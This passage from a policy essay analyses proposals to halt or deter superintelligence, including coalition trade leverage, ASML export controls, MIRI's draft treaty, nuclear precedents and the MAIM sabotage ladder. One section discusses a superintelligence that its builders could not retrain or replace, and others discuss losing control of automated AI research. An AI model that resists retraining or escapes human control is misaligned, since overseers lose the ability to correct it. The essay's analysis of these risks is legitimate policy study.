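| **With India** | **37.6** | **32%** | **2,196** | **27%** |

The first five easily pass the GDP test but have less than half the people they need. India alone would make up the difference. The EU and India could activate the agreement by themselves, with about 21.5% of world GDP and 23% of world population. Without India, the five would need roughly 900 million more people, about as many as live in Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil combined.

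India therefore nearly has a veto, and it may have less reason than Europe to slow AI down. The population test makes the coalition harder to dismiss as a club of rich countries, but neither test measures control of the chip supply chain. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, together have about 2% of the world's GDP and 0.5% of its people. A coalition without Taiwan could take effect and still have no direct control over the factories that make most advanced AI chips.

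With India, the group would have a larger economy than the United States, which produces about 26% of world GDP. If China joined, the group would produce almost half. But economic size gives members leverage only if they are willing to use it against the United States, and recent experience with the most valuable chokepoint is discouraging.

### What ASML gained for the Dutch

The Dutch have kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines from China since 2019. ASML also dominates the market for an older type, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, with Nikon as its only competitor. From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of DUV immersion machines to China as well. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments to find out whether control of ASML gave the Dutch any leverage.

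In October 2022, the United States restricted its own chip toolmakers before asking allies to do the same, and American officials described this as a down payment. The American and Dutch governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and Dutch controls followed in June. The Dutch government still issued licences that let ASML, the Dutch toolmaker, keep shipping its better DUV machines to China until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

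American officials objected when they learned of the shipments, and the Dutch revoked the licences. In October 2023, the United States also claimed authority over some less advanced ASML machines if they contained any American parts and were going to factories making advanced chips. The Dutch extended their controls to those machines in September 2024. The Dutch had gained some time, but the Americans got almost everything they wanted.

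Washington could have moved faster by using its foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology or software. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". The Biden administration held back mainly because it valued its alliances. None of the former American officials gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delay.

Former officials may be reluctant to admit they were afraid, and the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American customers or their suppliers. The case is therefore better evidence that Washington can coerce an ally than that a threat from the ally would fail. But the officials found such a threat hard to imagine, which is a problem for a coalition that would depend on making one.

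ASML's reliance on the United States explains much of this. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the EUV light source, and ASML has a large research site in Connecticut and builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The United States depends on Europe too, since only the German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) reports that Washington has also pressed European governments to control exports by Zeiss, the laser maker Trumpf and the chemical company BASF.

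Dylan concludes that a middle power needs a chokepoint that others cannot easily replace, must lose less from a cut-off than its opponent, and must withstand retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands meets only the first condition. A coalition could do better on the second condition because it could afford to compensate ASML, whose 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion was about 0.1% of the combined GDP of the EU, Japan, South Korea, the UK, Canada and India.

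If Washington retaliated by cutting off American parts, ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone. That would be a disaster for a government bargaining over trade and hoping to keep its exports, but it would achieve part of the aim of a coalition trying to stop AI by limiting advanced chips. Retaliation outside the chip industry, such as restricting a country's access to finance or reducing its military support, would be harder to absorb.

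### The alliances these countries already have

Many possible members belong to Pax Silica, a very different coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to build supply chains for chips, AI and minerals that rely less on China. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, Japan, South Korea and the UK were among the first seven signatories. India joined later, and the Netherlands signed in 2026. Canada and Taiwan have taken part in meetings without signing.

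Signing Pax Silica would not legally prevent a country from joining a coalition against superintelligence. Bertuzzi's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that the European Commission checked with the State Department and described the declaration as political and non-binding. France still objected strongly, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands favoured joining. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* explains that countries that sign get help buying American AI. Under the middle-power plan, these governments would have to work together against Washington to limit AI, even though they are now coordinating their chip policies with it to get more.

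Congress is meanwhile considering the MATCH Act, which would leave allies less choice over chipmaking tools. It would ban exports of DUV immersion machines to China and require licences, which would normally be refused, to service machines in designated Chinese factories. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version would give allies 150 days to adopt comparable controls, with a possible 90-day extension. If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions itself.

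The Dutch government has openly opposed the MATCH Act. Its foreign minister said in November 2026 that the government was focused on stopping the bill, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten is seeking European support. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). So far, these objections have had little effect. In early December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill, like the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence package, and Eastland was told that the bill had barely changed.

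A country that hosts a chokepoint does not necessarily control it. If the bill becomes law, the United States will be using ASML as a chokepoint against China over Dutch objections.

### How long a cut-off would take to bite

China's experience shows that a ban on chipmaking tools takes effect slowly. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. According to IO+, two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion.

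Refusing to service machines works faster. IO+ expects a Chinese factory's output of usable chips to decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. Some experts quoted in ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* think the machines could stop working within a year. But the engineers who maintain the machines in China are mostly Chinese and could go to work for someone else, although spare parts would be harder to replace.

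The coalition would face the same delays with the United States. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, and withholding them would slow the building of new factories, but existing ones would keep producing chips. Cutting off the supply of chips would work much faster, but Taiwan would have to take part, and it relies on American support against China.

Even a complete embargo would leave installed chips running. Epoch AI estimates that about 14 million H100-equivalents went to the United States from 2022 to 2025. A tenth of them, running at 40% of peak speed, could reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP in about 20 days. Freezing the compute available for training, like a binding cap, would delay a system that was two years away by about one to three years. American companies could shorten the delay by moving chips from serving customers to training.

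The researchers expect that the superpowers could build their own supply chains within a few years, so the coalition would have to act early. They also concede that once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. Sanctions would therefore work best before the danger is obvious, but that is also when governments have the least reason to impose them.

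### Pressure on one member at a time

Collective penalties are supposed to prevent a superpower from singling out one country, but Washington can still make separate offers and threats. It could promise South Korea better access to AI, threaten Canada with tariffs, or remind Japan how much it depends on American forces. It could also pressure Britain, whose nuclear submarines carry American-made missiles. A government that left early might get better terms than one that held out, which gives each member a reason to leave first.

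The United States could also put pressure on coalition members by cutting off their access to AI services. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes an American directive in June 2026 that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Coalition members that had already stopped importing American AI would be less exposed to this threat, but only because they would already have given up those services.

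One of the researchers, answering critics online, called bilateral pressure a good point that there had not been time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. These could help a government resist, since a minister could tell Washington that withdrawal would be ruinous. The Dutch used American pressure in a similar way in 2023, when Washington's claim of authority over ASML's machines let them tell Beijing that they had no choice. But heavy exit penalties would also discourage countries from signing, and the remaining members would have to impose them on a friendly country already under American pressure.

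The researcher put more weight on conviction. A government with superficial motives might be easy to buy off, but leaders would be hard to tempt if they thought that even the best outcome of the race would leave their state under American control. I find this persuasive about such leaders, though there is little sign that they govern any country in the table. The researcher also doubted that the coalition could form quickly enough to avoid using its penalties, and hoped that economic measures would at least slow the superpowers while members prepared a military deterrent.

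### Using the same leverage to get access

Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, wants middle powers to use their leverage to keep their access to frontier AI. In return for that access, they would help the United States beat China. They would host data centres, invest in the leading companies and adopt AI widely, so that cutting them off would be expensive. If Washington refused access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

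This requires much less of Washington than the coalition does. American companies want foreign customers, whereas under a halt the United States would have to give up the race. The threat to supply China still faces the problems of American parts in ASML's machines and reliance on American military protection, and Forethought admits that the threat is far outside what governments currently consider.

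Some of its proposals could serve either plan. For example, allies might demand kill switches on American data centres so that they could destroy the centres if Washington withdrew access. The switches could also enforce a halt, and they would work on chips already installed, which a trade embargo cannot reach. But Washington would have to agree to the switches first.

Forethought would also have middle powers demand a pause if the United States seemed about to dominate the world. The pause would be temporary, because Forethought expects someone to build superintelligence eventually. The middle powers would then ask for a superintelligence designed to refuse orders to crush other countries. This would be binding only if the United States could not retrain or replace the system, which amounts to permanently handing military and political power to AI. Verifying it would require working out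 whether the AI would win a conflict with everyone who might try to overrule it.

The two strategies compete for the same countries. A Dutch or Korean government that secured reliable access to American AI would have less reason to join a boycott of it, and Washington could offer access to the members the coalition most needed. Forethought's threat to switch sides could also speed up China's AI programme, while a coalition for restraint wants to slow such programmes down.

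## States that refuse or break a ban

Whoever starts an agreement on AI, some governments may refuse to join, and some that join may cheat or leave. Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence built outside an agreement would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by the standard of their draft, even one exception would be too many. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties and is credited with limiting the number of nuclear powers, but it would not meet that standard, because India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining and North Korea built them after leaving.

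### A small country that stays outside

A small country can weaken a ban without coming close to building superintelligence. In a post about countries that refuse to join, MIRI worries that AI researchers would move to them. Few people have the necessary skills, so a few dozen emigrants could transform a weak programme. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top companies at about 5,000, and quote the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to build a frontier model.

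A member could send its forbidden research to a country outside the agreement and deny any connection. Researchers there could keep improving chips and algorithms, so a dangerous project would need less hardware each year. Companies outside the agreement could undercut those that pay for safety and monitoring, and the companies they undercut might lobby their governments not to join. Members would also have to watch every outsider. The cost per member would be highest at the start, when there were many outsiders and few members.

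Under MIRI's proposal, countries that join could use supervised computing clusters for beneficial applications. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and cover part of their costs. Members would also ban AI services from non-member countries, so a company that undercut the agreement would lose its largest markets. These terms resemble the middle-power coalition's trade measures, but the United States and China would back them.

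Denying outsiders chips would probably do more than any of this. A country with 1,000 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would need about 40 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. MIRI adds that chips wear out, so an outsider's stock would shrink. But if a tenth of its chips failed each year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the remaining chips could still do 2.7 times as much as the year before. MIRI thinks a country with little compute would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. That seems reasonable as long as coalition members stop publishing new methods, because otherwise the country could get most of that research from their laboratories.

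The draft's ban on assisting forbidden research would also apply to members' citizens and companies abroad. An American engineer who moved to a country that hadn't joined to do such research would risk arrest. Governments would discourage experts from travelling to rogue states and would pay former AI developers to do safer research, making them more expensive to hire away. The precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. These measures wouldn't bind the citizens of countries outside the agreement, so such a country would be harder to stop if it had good engineers of its own.

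The two-country game gives a rough idea of how reliable the coalition's defences need to be. Suppose a small country's leaders see no danger in AI. They expect 10 points from building AGI alone and 6 from joining the agreement and using tool AI. If the coalition stops their project, they get 0, because members also cut them off from tool AI. They will try to build AGI only if they think the coalition has less than a 40% chance of stopping them. But a ruler who believed AGI would save the regime might value it at 50 points, and would try to build it unless that chance was at least 88%.

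### A member that cheats or leaves

Members of the agreement would have a quick procedure for settling suspicions. A government that received a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The complaining government could then ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. If the Council agreed, the country being inspected would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials from another member could search anyone leaving in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

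Six days is fast for diplomacy, but in that time a government that seized a data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the draft's training limit 20 times over. Inspectors would already be watching such a site, though, and would raise the alarm immediately. The complaint procedure is better suited to ambiguous cases, such as a small unregistered cluster or research that may or may not be legal.

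If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

A country could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The NPT has a similar clause but requires only three months' notice, according to Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty*. During the 12 months, the departing country would have to hand over or disable its monitored chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the historical precedents they found.

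A government that was leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to obey this rule, and one willing to give up its chips would have little reason to leave. The rule is mainly useful as a warning, because refusing to hand over chips would show the other countries what the government intended. It also makes joining riskier, since a government that later changed its mind would have to give up its chips before leaving. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers that would not depend on the departing country's cooperation, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, but they left these out of the draft.

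Article XII of the draft lets members take "protective actions" against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, who is trying to build superintelligence. Members would try economic and diplomatic pressure first, except in emergencies.

| Measure | Use against AI | Nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Economic and diplomatic pressure | Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, appeal to the UN Security Council | UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea |
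| Cyber operations | Sabotage of AI development | Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010 |
| Seizure | Taking chip clusters | Disarmament of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Military action | Disabling or destroying AI hardware | Bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in June 2025 |

Any force a member used would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not be used to change a regime or take territory. The member would publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping as soon as security allowed. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

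The draft's weak point is how little evidence a member needs before it acts. Because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of what GPT-4 took, could provide grounds for an air strike. The proportionality requirement might prevent a strike, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it was proportionate.

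### A superpower that defects

These procedures would break down if the United States or China violated the agreement. Either could use its veto on the Council to block a finding against itself, and therefore any penalty. The Council could refer disputes to the United Nations, but both countries have a veto in the Security Council too. The veto would also protect a superpower that misused Article XII. If the United States bombed a small country's data centre on weak evidence, the Council could condemn the strike only with American consent.

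Only fear of the other's response would then deter either superpower from breaking the agreement. If one broke it, the other could impose sanctions, sabotage its rival's AI project or attack it, though attacking a nuclear power could lead to nuclear war. The easiest response would be to resume its own training, because it would still have its data centres. MIRI accepts that a government with its own hardware might resume training if it wasn't sure it could stop its rival.

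The threat to resume would deter a government only if it did not expect to win the race anyway. In the two-country game, suppose the defector's head start gives it a chance w of winning. Defection beats mutual restraint if

10w(1 − p) − 100p > 6,

where p is the risk of catastrophe. When p is 1%, a government would defect if it put its chance of winning above 71%. When p is 5%, no head start is large enough. Deterrence between superpowers therefore works best when both take the danger seriously. If one does not, preventing a secret head start matters more than threatening it with punishment.

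### North Korea and the timing of sanctions

North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows how little a notice period may achieve. After intelligence suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) demanded a special inspection. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. When it finally left in January 2003, it gave one day's notice, claiming it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993.

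The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, days after its first nuclear test. Inspectors have had no access since 2009, according to Antena 3's *Coreea de Nord accelerează producția de arme nucleare* (2026). In April 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, put the arsenal at a few dozen warheads (The Straits Times, *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*). South Korea's defence minister estimated it at 80 to 120 in August, according to i24NEWS's *South Korea estimates North Korea holds up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026). The programme is still growing. In November, Grossi told his agency's board about the expansion of an older enrichment plant, according to Zwirko's *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (2026).

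Sanctions imposed economic costs on North Korea but did not stop it from building nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They came more than three years after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar delay with AI could give someone time to build superintelligence, so sanctions would have to begin when chips went missing or a government refused an inspection. Denying a country chips might work better than sanctions did, because North Korea could produce its own plutonium and enriched uranium but cannot make advanced AI chips.

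In 1994, the United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site but negotiated instead, partly because a war could have devastated Seoul. North Korea had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, so even a small country without nuclear weapons may be able to deter an attack on its data centres.

### Iran and the cost of force

The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, the precedent that *If Anyone Builds It* cites for enforcement by force, set Iran back. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* quotes Grossi as saying that they "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to acquire nuclear weapons, though a country with the necessary knowledge could rebuild. In October 2026, he told the Security Council that the IAEA had seen no repair work at the damaged sites since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès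 à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

But the strikes also ended the inspectors' access. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they inspected Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. They can no longer account for 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began before they could. They have not seen the plant or confirmed where it is.

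Sanctions also set back inspections. Iran agreed in September 2025 to let inspectors into undamaged facilities, but stopped implementing the deal after the UN reimposed sanctions that month, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. In November, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not return to the bombed sites until the war was definitively over.

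An attack on an AI project could leave the same uncertainty. Bombs can destroy chips, and a country cut off from suppliers would struggle to replace them. But someone could already have removed an advanced model's weights on a portable drive. The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program was less provocative than bombing and did not start a war, but Iran later enriched uranium to 60%.

Force can also make membership of a treaty look worthless. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a lawmaker who complained that the treaty had not protected Iran from attacks by nuclear powers. Iran was still a member in mid-November, when Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a serious national demand in Iran* (2026) quoted another member of parliament calling withdrawal a "serious national demand". Tehran also accuses its enemies of using inspectors' authority as cover for military action.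 Military action followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. If an AI agreement authorised strikes, members would have the same reason to fear its inspectors.

### Countries that gave up nuclear programmes

Taiwan is a more encouraging precedent. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist in its nuclear programme, passed information to the CIA and fled to the United States in 1988. Washington then made Taiwan close the programme before it had a bomb. This worked because an insider revealed the project in time and Taiwan depended on American protection. The AI draft's offer of asylum to whistleblowers could help produce similar outcomes, but only in countries that depend on a member for trade or protection.

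South Africa shows that a government can disarm even after building nuclear weapons. It built six, dismantled them around 1990 as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, and later opened its records to inspectors. It disarmed partly because of outside pressure and partly because of domestic changes that no treaty could have brought about.

The experiences of Libya and Ukraine make disarmament look dangerous. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances, and Russia later invaded. North Korea has cited Libya as a reason to keep its weapons. A country that handed over its AI chips would need a more reliable promise of safety than Libya or Ukraine received.

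### The legality of a strike

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except when the Security Council authorises it or, under Article 51, in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues appeal to Article 51, arguing that superintelligence would be so fast and dangerous that self-defence might require a state to act first. This is their own interpretation, and Article 51 does not mention attacks that have yet to happen.

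Many governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming, with no other means and no time to deliberate. A training run that lasts months does not easily meet that test. Its builders may also have no intention of attacking anyone, and a laboratory accident is not an armed attack in the usual sense.

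The best legal argument for a strike on a training run is that it might be the last chance to act. Some lawyers would consider an attack imminent if waiting would make defence impossible, even if the attack was not due for some time. If nobody could stop a superintelligence once it was running, the last chance would come during training. But the state that strikes would need evidence that this particular run was likely to produce superintelligence. The draft treaty replaces that evidence with an assumption based on compute, which a country that never signed has no duty to accept.

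Governments may attack a state that refuses or breaks an AI ban, but past strikes on nuclear sites offer little support for the legality of doing so. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was not yet operating. Before the June 2025 strikes on Iran, the IAEA had "no indication" of a systematic Iranian programme to build a weapon, according to CNA.

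An AI treaty could not simply create a right to use force against states that refuse or break a ban. Members might consent in advance to force on their own territory, but a government could withdraw its consent when it became the target. The UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties, and a treaty cannot remove the rights of a country that has not joined. The safest legal route would be a Security Council resolution that declared unauthorised work on superintelligence a threat to peace and authorised force against it. Any of the five permanent members could veto the resolution, so in practice this route could be used against small countries but not against the United States or China.

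### Whether authorising strikes makes war more likely

An obvious objection to Article XII is that it would make attacks easier to justify. A government that wanted to weaken a rival could claim to have found a forbidden AI project, and other members would already have promised not to retaliate against a legitimate strike. MIRI replies that governments that understood the danger might attack even without the agreement, and that the agreement would give them inspections and sanctions to try first and rules to follow if those failed. Scher and colleagues add that an explicit threat deters violations better than an unstated one.

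Both sides could be partly right, because the number of strikes depends on how many countries break the rules and how often others respond with force. Suppose that one violation in five would lead to a strike without Article XII, and three in five would with it. Article XII would then reduce strikes only if it prevented more than two-thirds of violations. It would not deter innocent activity that looked suspicious, so mistaken strikes could triple.

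The draft's limits on force would help most when the attacker wanted only to stop an AI project. A public list of targets and conditions for ending the attack would reassure the country under attack that it did not face an invasion. The limits would do less to restrain a government looking for a pretext, especially if it could veto the Council's review.

Scher and colleagues hope members would wait for the dispute procedure before attacking, but their draft does not require it. Members could agree not to strike unless the suspected country had refused an inspection or inspectors had found a violation. That would prevent many mistaken attacks, but it could give a project that did violate the ban several more days to run.

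## Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence by threatened sabotage

MIRI's draft treaty would authorise attacks on forbidden AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that powerful states will threaten such attacks with or without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data.

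"Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that no country can safely race to dominate AI, because its rivals will act to stop it. This answers critics who say that restraint is too risky because rivals will race. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage it. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower knew that a nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply.

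### From premises to stalemate

The argument runs as follows:

1. Rivals would see superintelligence as a threat to their survival, as Aguirre also argues, whether or not its builder kept control of it. Weapons designed with it might overpower even nuclear-armed states.
2. Large AI projects are easy to spy on and damage, and very hard to protect.
3. Rivals would therefore disable any project that seemed likely to succeed, and a state that understood this would not attempt one.

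Aguirre expects the conflict to end in catastrophic war, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate, mainly because a government that can stop a rival's project with a cyberattack does not have to start a war.

"Superintelligence Strategy" supports its case for deterrence by sabotage by describing how hard it would be to defend a large data centre. Nothing can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and could raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could threaten something else the builder valued.

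Superintelligence Strategy aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that AI carries out without people. It describes a hypothetical AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. According to the paper, people who started such a process at full speed would very probably lose control of it.

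A government afraid of losing the race might accept that danger. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would tolerate a risk of 10% or more, and contrast this with the Manhattan Project. When its scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

### The ladder and the measures to keep it stable

Superintelligence Strategy describes an escalation ladder for a government that wants to stop a rival's AI project. The government would start with espionage and escalate only as far as it had to. The next steps are covert sabotage, which makes a training run go wrong without an obvious cause, and then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Physical attacks on the same targets come after that, though the paper describes them as probably unnecessary. The last step is broader hostilities,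 including threats against things unrelated to AI.

Stealing a model's weights also counts as covert sabotage on this escalation ladder. Theft helps counter a bid for dominance by narrowing the builder's lead, but it doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of the AI, because two governments then have a copy of the dangerous system.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to maintain itself. They recommend that governments:

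- explain their escalation ladders to one another, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war;
- improve their cyberattacks, so that they need not use missiles;
- build large data centres far from cities;
- agree not to fortify AI projects, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences;
- open data centres to some form of inspection, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

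"Superintelligence Strategy" says AI companies should keep their models safe from terrorists, but calls it implausible to keep them safe from a superpower. It says that more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would drive talent abroad. Oddly, the paper's advice against fortification also counts against such security, which would make it harder for rivals to spy on a company's work and to stop it with cyberattacks.

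### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Terrorists and small rogue states may not respond to threats, so the strategy is to deny them dangerous AI. Governments would track advanced chips as carefully as enriched uranium. Companies would protect model weights, check who was using the most dangerous capabilities, and train models to refuse harmful requests. States would agree not to release the weights of any AI with an expert's knowledge of viruses. Hendrycks and colleagues think Washington and Beijing could cooperate on these measures even while threatening each other's projects, because neither wants terrorists to have biological weapons.

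The last part of the strategy is for states to compete in other ways. They would manufacture drones and AI chips at home and give AI agents legal duties, such as loyalty to the people the agents work for. They would also use AI in military command, but people would still have to approve severe or escalatory attacks.

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that Western countries make AI chips at home so that they rely less on Taiwan, since a Chinese invasion could cut off their supply of new chips. But that reliance is also one of the vulnerabilities that would let China stop an American project, so a country that followed all the paper's advice on competitiveness would be harder to deter.

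### How far it is a plan for restraint

Superintelligence Strategy rejects a voluntary moratorium. It argues that military organisations want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that nobody could check that rivals had stopped. It adds that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". This is a fair criticism of a pause that relies on goodwill, but it does not refute MIRI's draft, which includes both inspections and force.

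Superintelligence Strategy opposes a state-run race for dominance just as strongly. It argues that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be visible to satellites and open to attack, and that China would not wait quietly for it to succeed. Even if the project survived and its builders kept control, China would, in its view, treat the attempt as a severe escalation.

Between these two positions, the strategy would let companies keep building more capable general systems, selling agents and using AI to assist researchers. Superintelligence Strategy treats AGI as too vague a term to base policy on, and proposes watching instead for advanced cyberattack skills, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. Only the last is clearly a bid for dominance, so the strategy restrains AI development about as much as the narrow version of ControlAI's ban on self-improvement.

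The restraint is also temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues say their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress". They hope that growing wealth will improve relations between the powers, which could then run a slow recursion under joint supervision and share the resulting superintelligence. The paper says less about keeping AI within the limits of tools, although they do want AI to stay under direct human control.

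*Superintelligence Strategy* denies that it is calling for attacks and compares its analysis to Cold War work on nuclear deterrence. But it also recommends ways to preserve the standoff. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a version of the argument for general readers, presents MAIM as a way to maintain strategic advantage as well as prevent escalation. Chinese officials could reasonably question whether it would maintain an American advantage over China.

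In December 2025, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separated the prediction from the recommendation. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He took the case of an America that leads the race, and estimated how likely each step of the prediction was:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence | about 70% |
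| If so, China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks | about 60% |
| If so, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance of the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues call the default. The probabilities are one careful researcher's judgements, and the product is sensitive to them. If each claim were 80% likely, it would be 51%.

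Delaney adds that one can accept the prediction and still dislike the result. Whether MAIM is better than an American victory depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help people learn to control AI, and how one values a future shared with China.

### Seeing a rival's progress in time

Governments can't sabotage a project they haven't noticed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres don't reliably show how close a country is to superintelligence, because a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its American counterparts, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Arnold also points out that dozens of sites may be doing relevant work, and that spies who check a rival's progress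 can also steal its methods.

A government could miss a rival's breakthrough, or it could mistake a new cloud-computing service for a superintelligence project and attack without cause. Either mistake could be disastrous. Each side would also know that the other was afraid, and might strike first to avoid being attacked.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is secretly running a recursion, and that spies would detect a real one 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 10% of cases where there was none. An alarm would then be right only 32% of the time. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1%, that figure would rise to 83%.

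Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, both at the Center for AI Safety, reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened governments would consider attacking even without MAIM, which at least gives them reasons to exchange information first. This is a good answer to someone who prefers an unrestricted race, but it is less useful against someone who prefers a treaty with inspections from the start, since MAIM would depend on spies until inspections existed.

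### Where to draw the line

MAIM also requires countries to have some understanding of what would provoke an attack. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that fully automated research is a very late place to draw the line. Companies automate their research gradually, so a country could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier is also difficult, because training a model to be a better programmer will usually make it a better AI researcher. Its abilities may also improve after training in ways its makers did not foresee.

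Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent does not need a precise line. The United States has hinted that it might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how devastating, and nobody has taken down its power grid. Governments could clarify the line in regular talks. If talks failed, the other side would learn from a first act of minor sabotage that it had gone too far. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft. Nobody knows exactly what one would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still makes Russia more careful.

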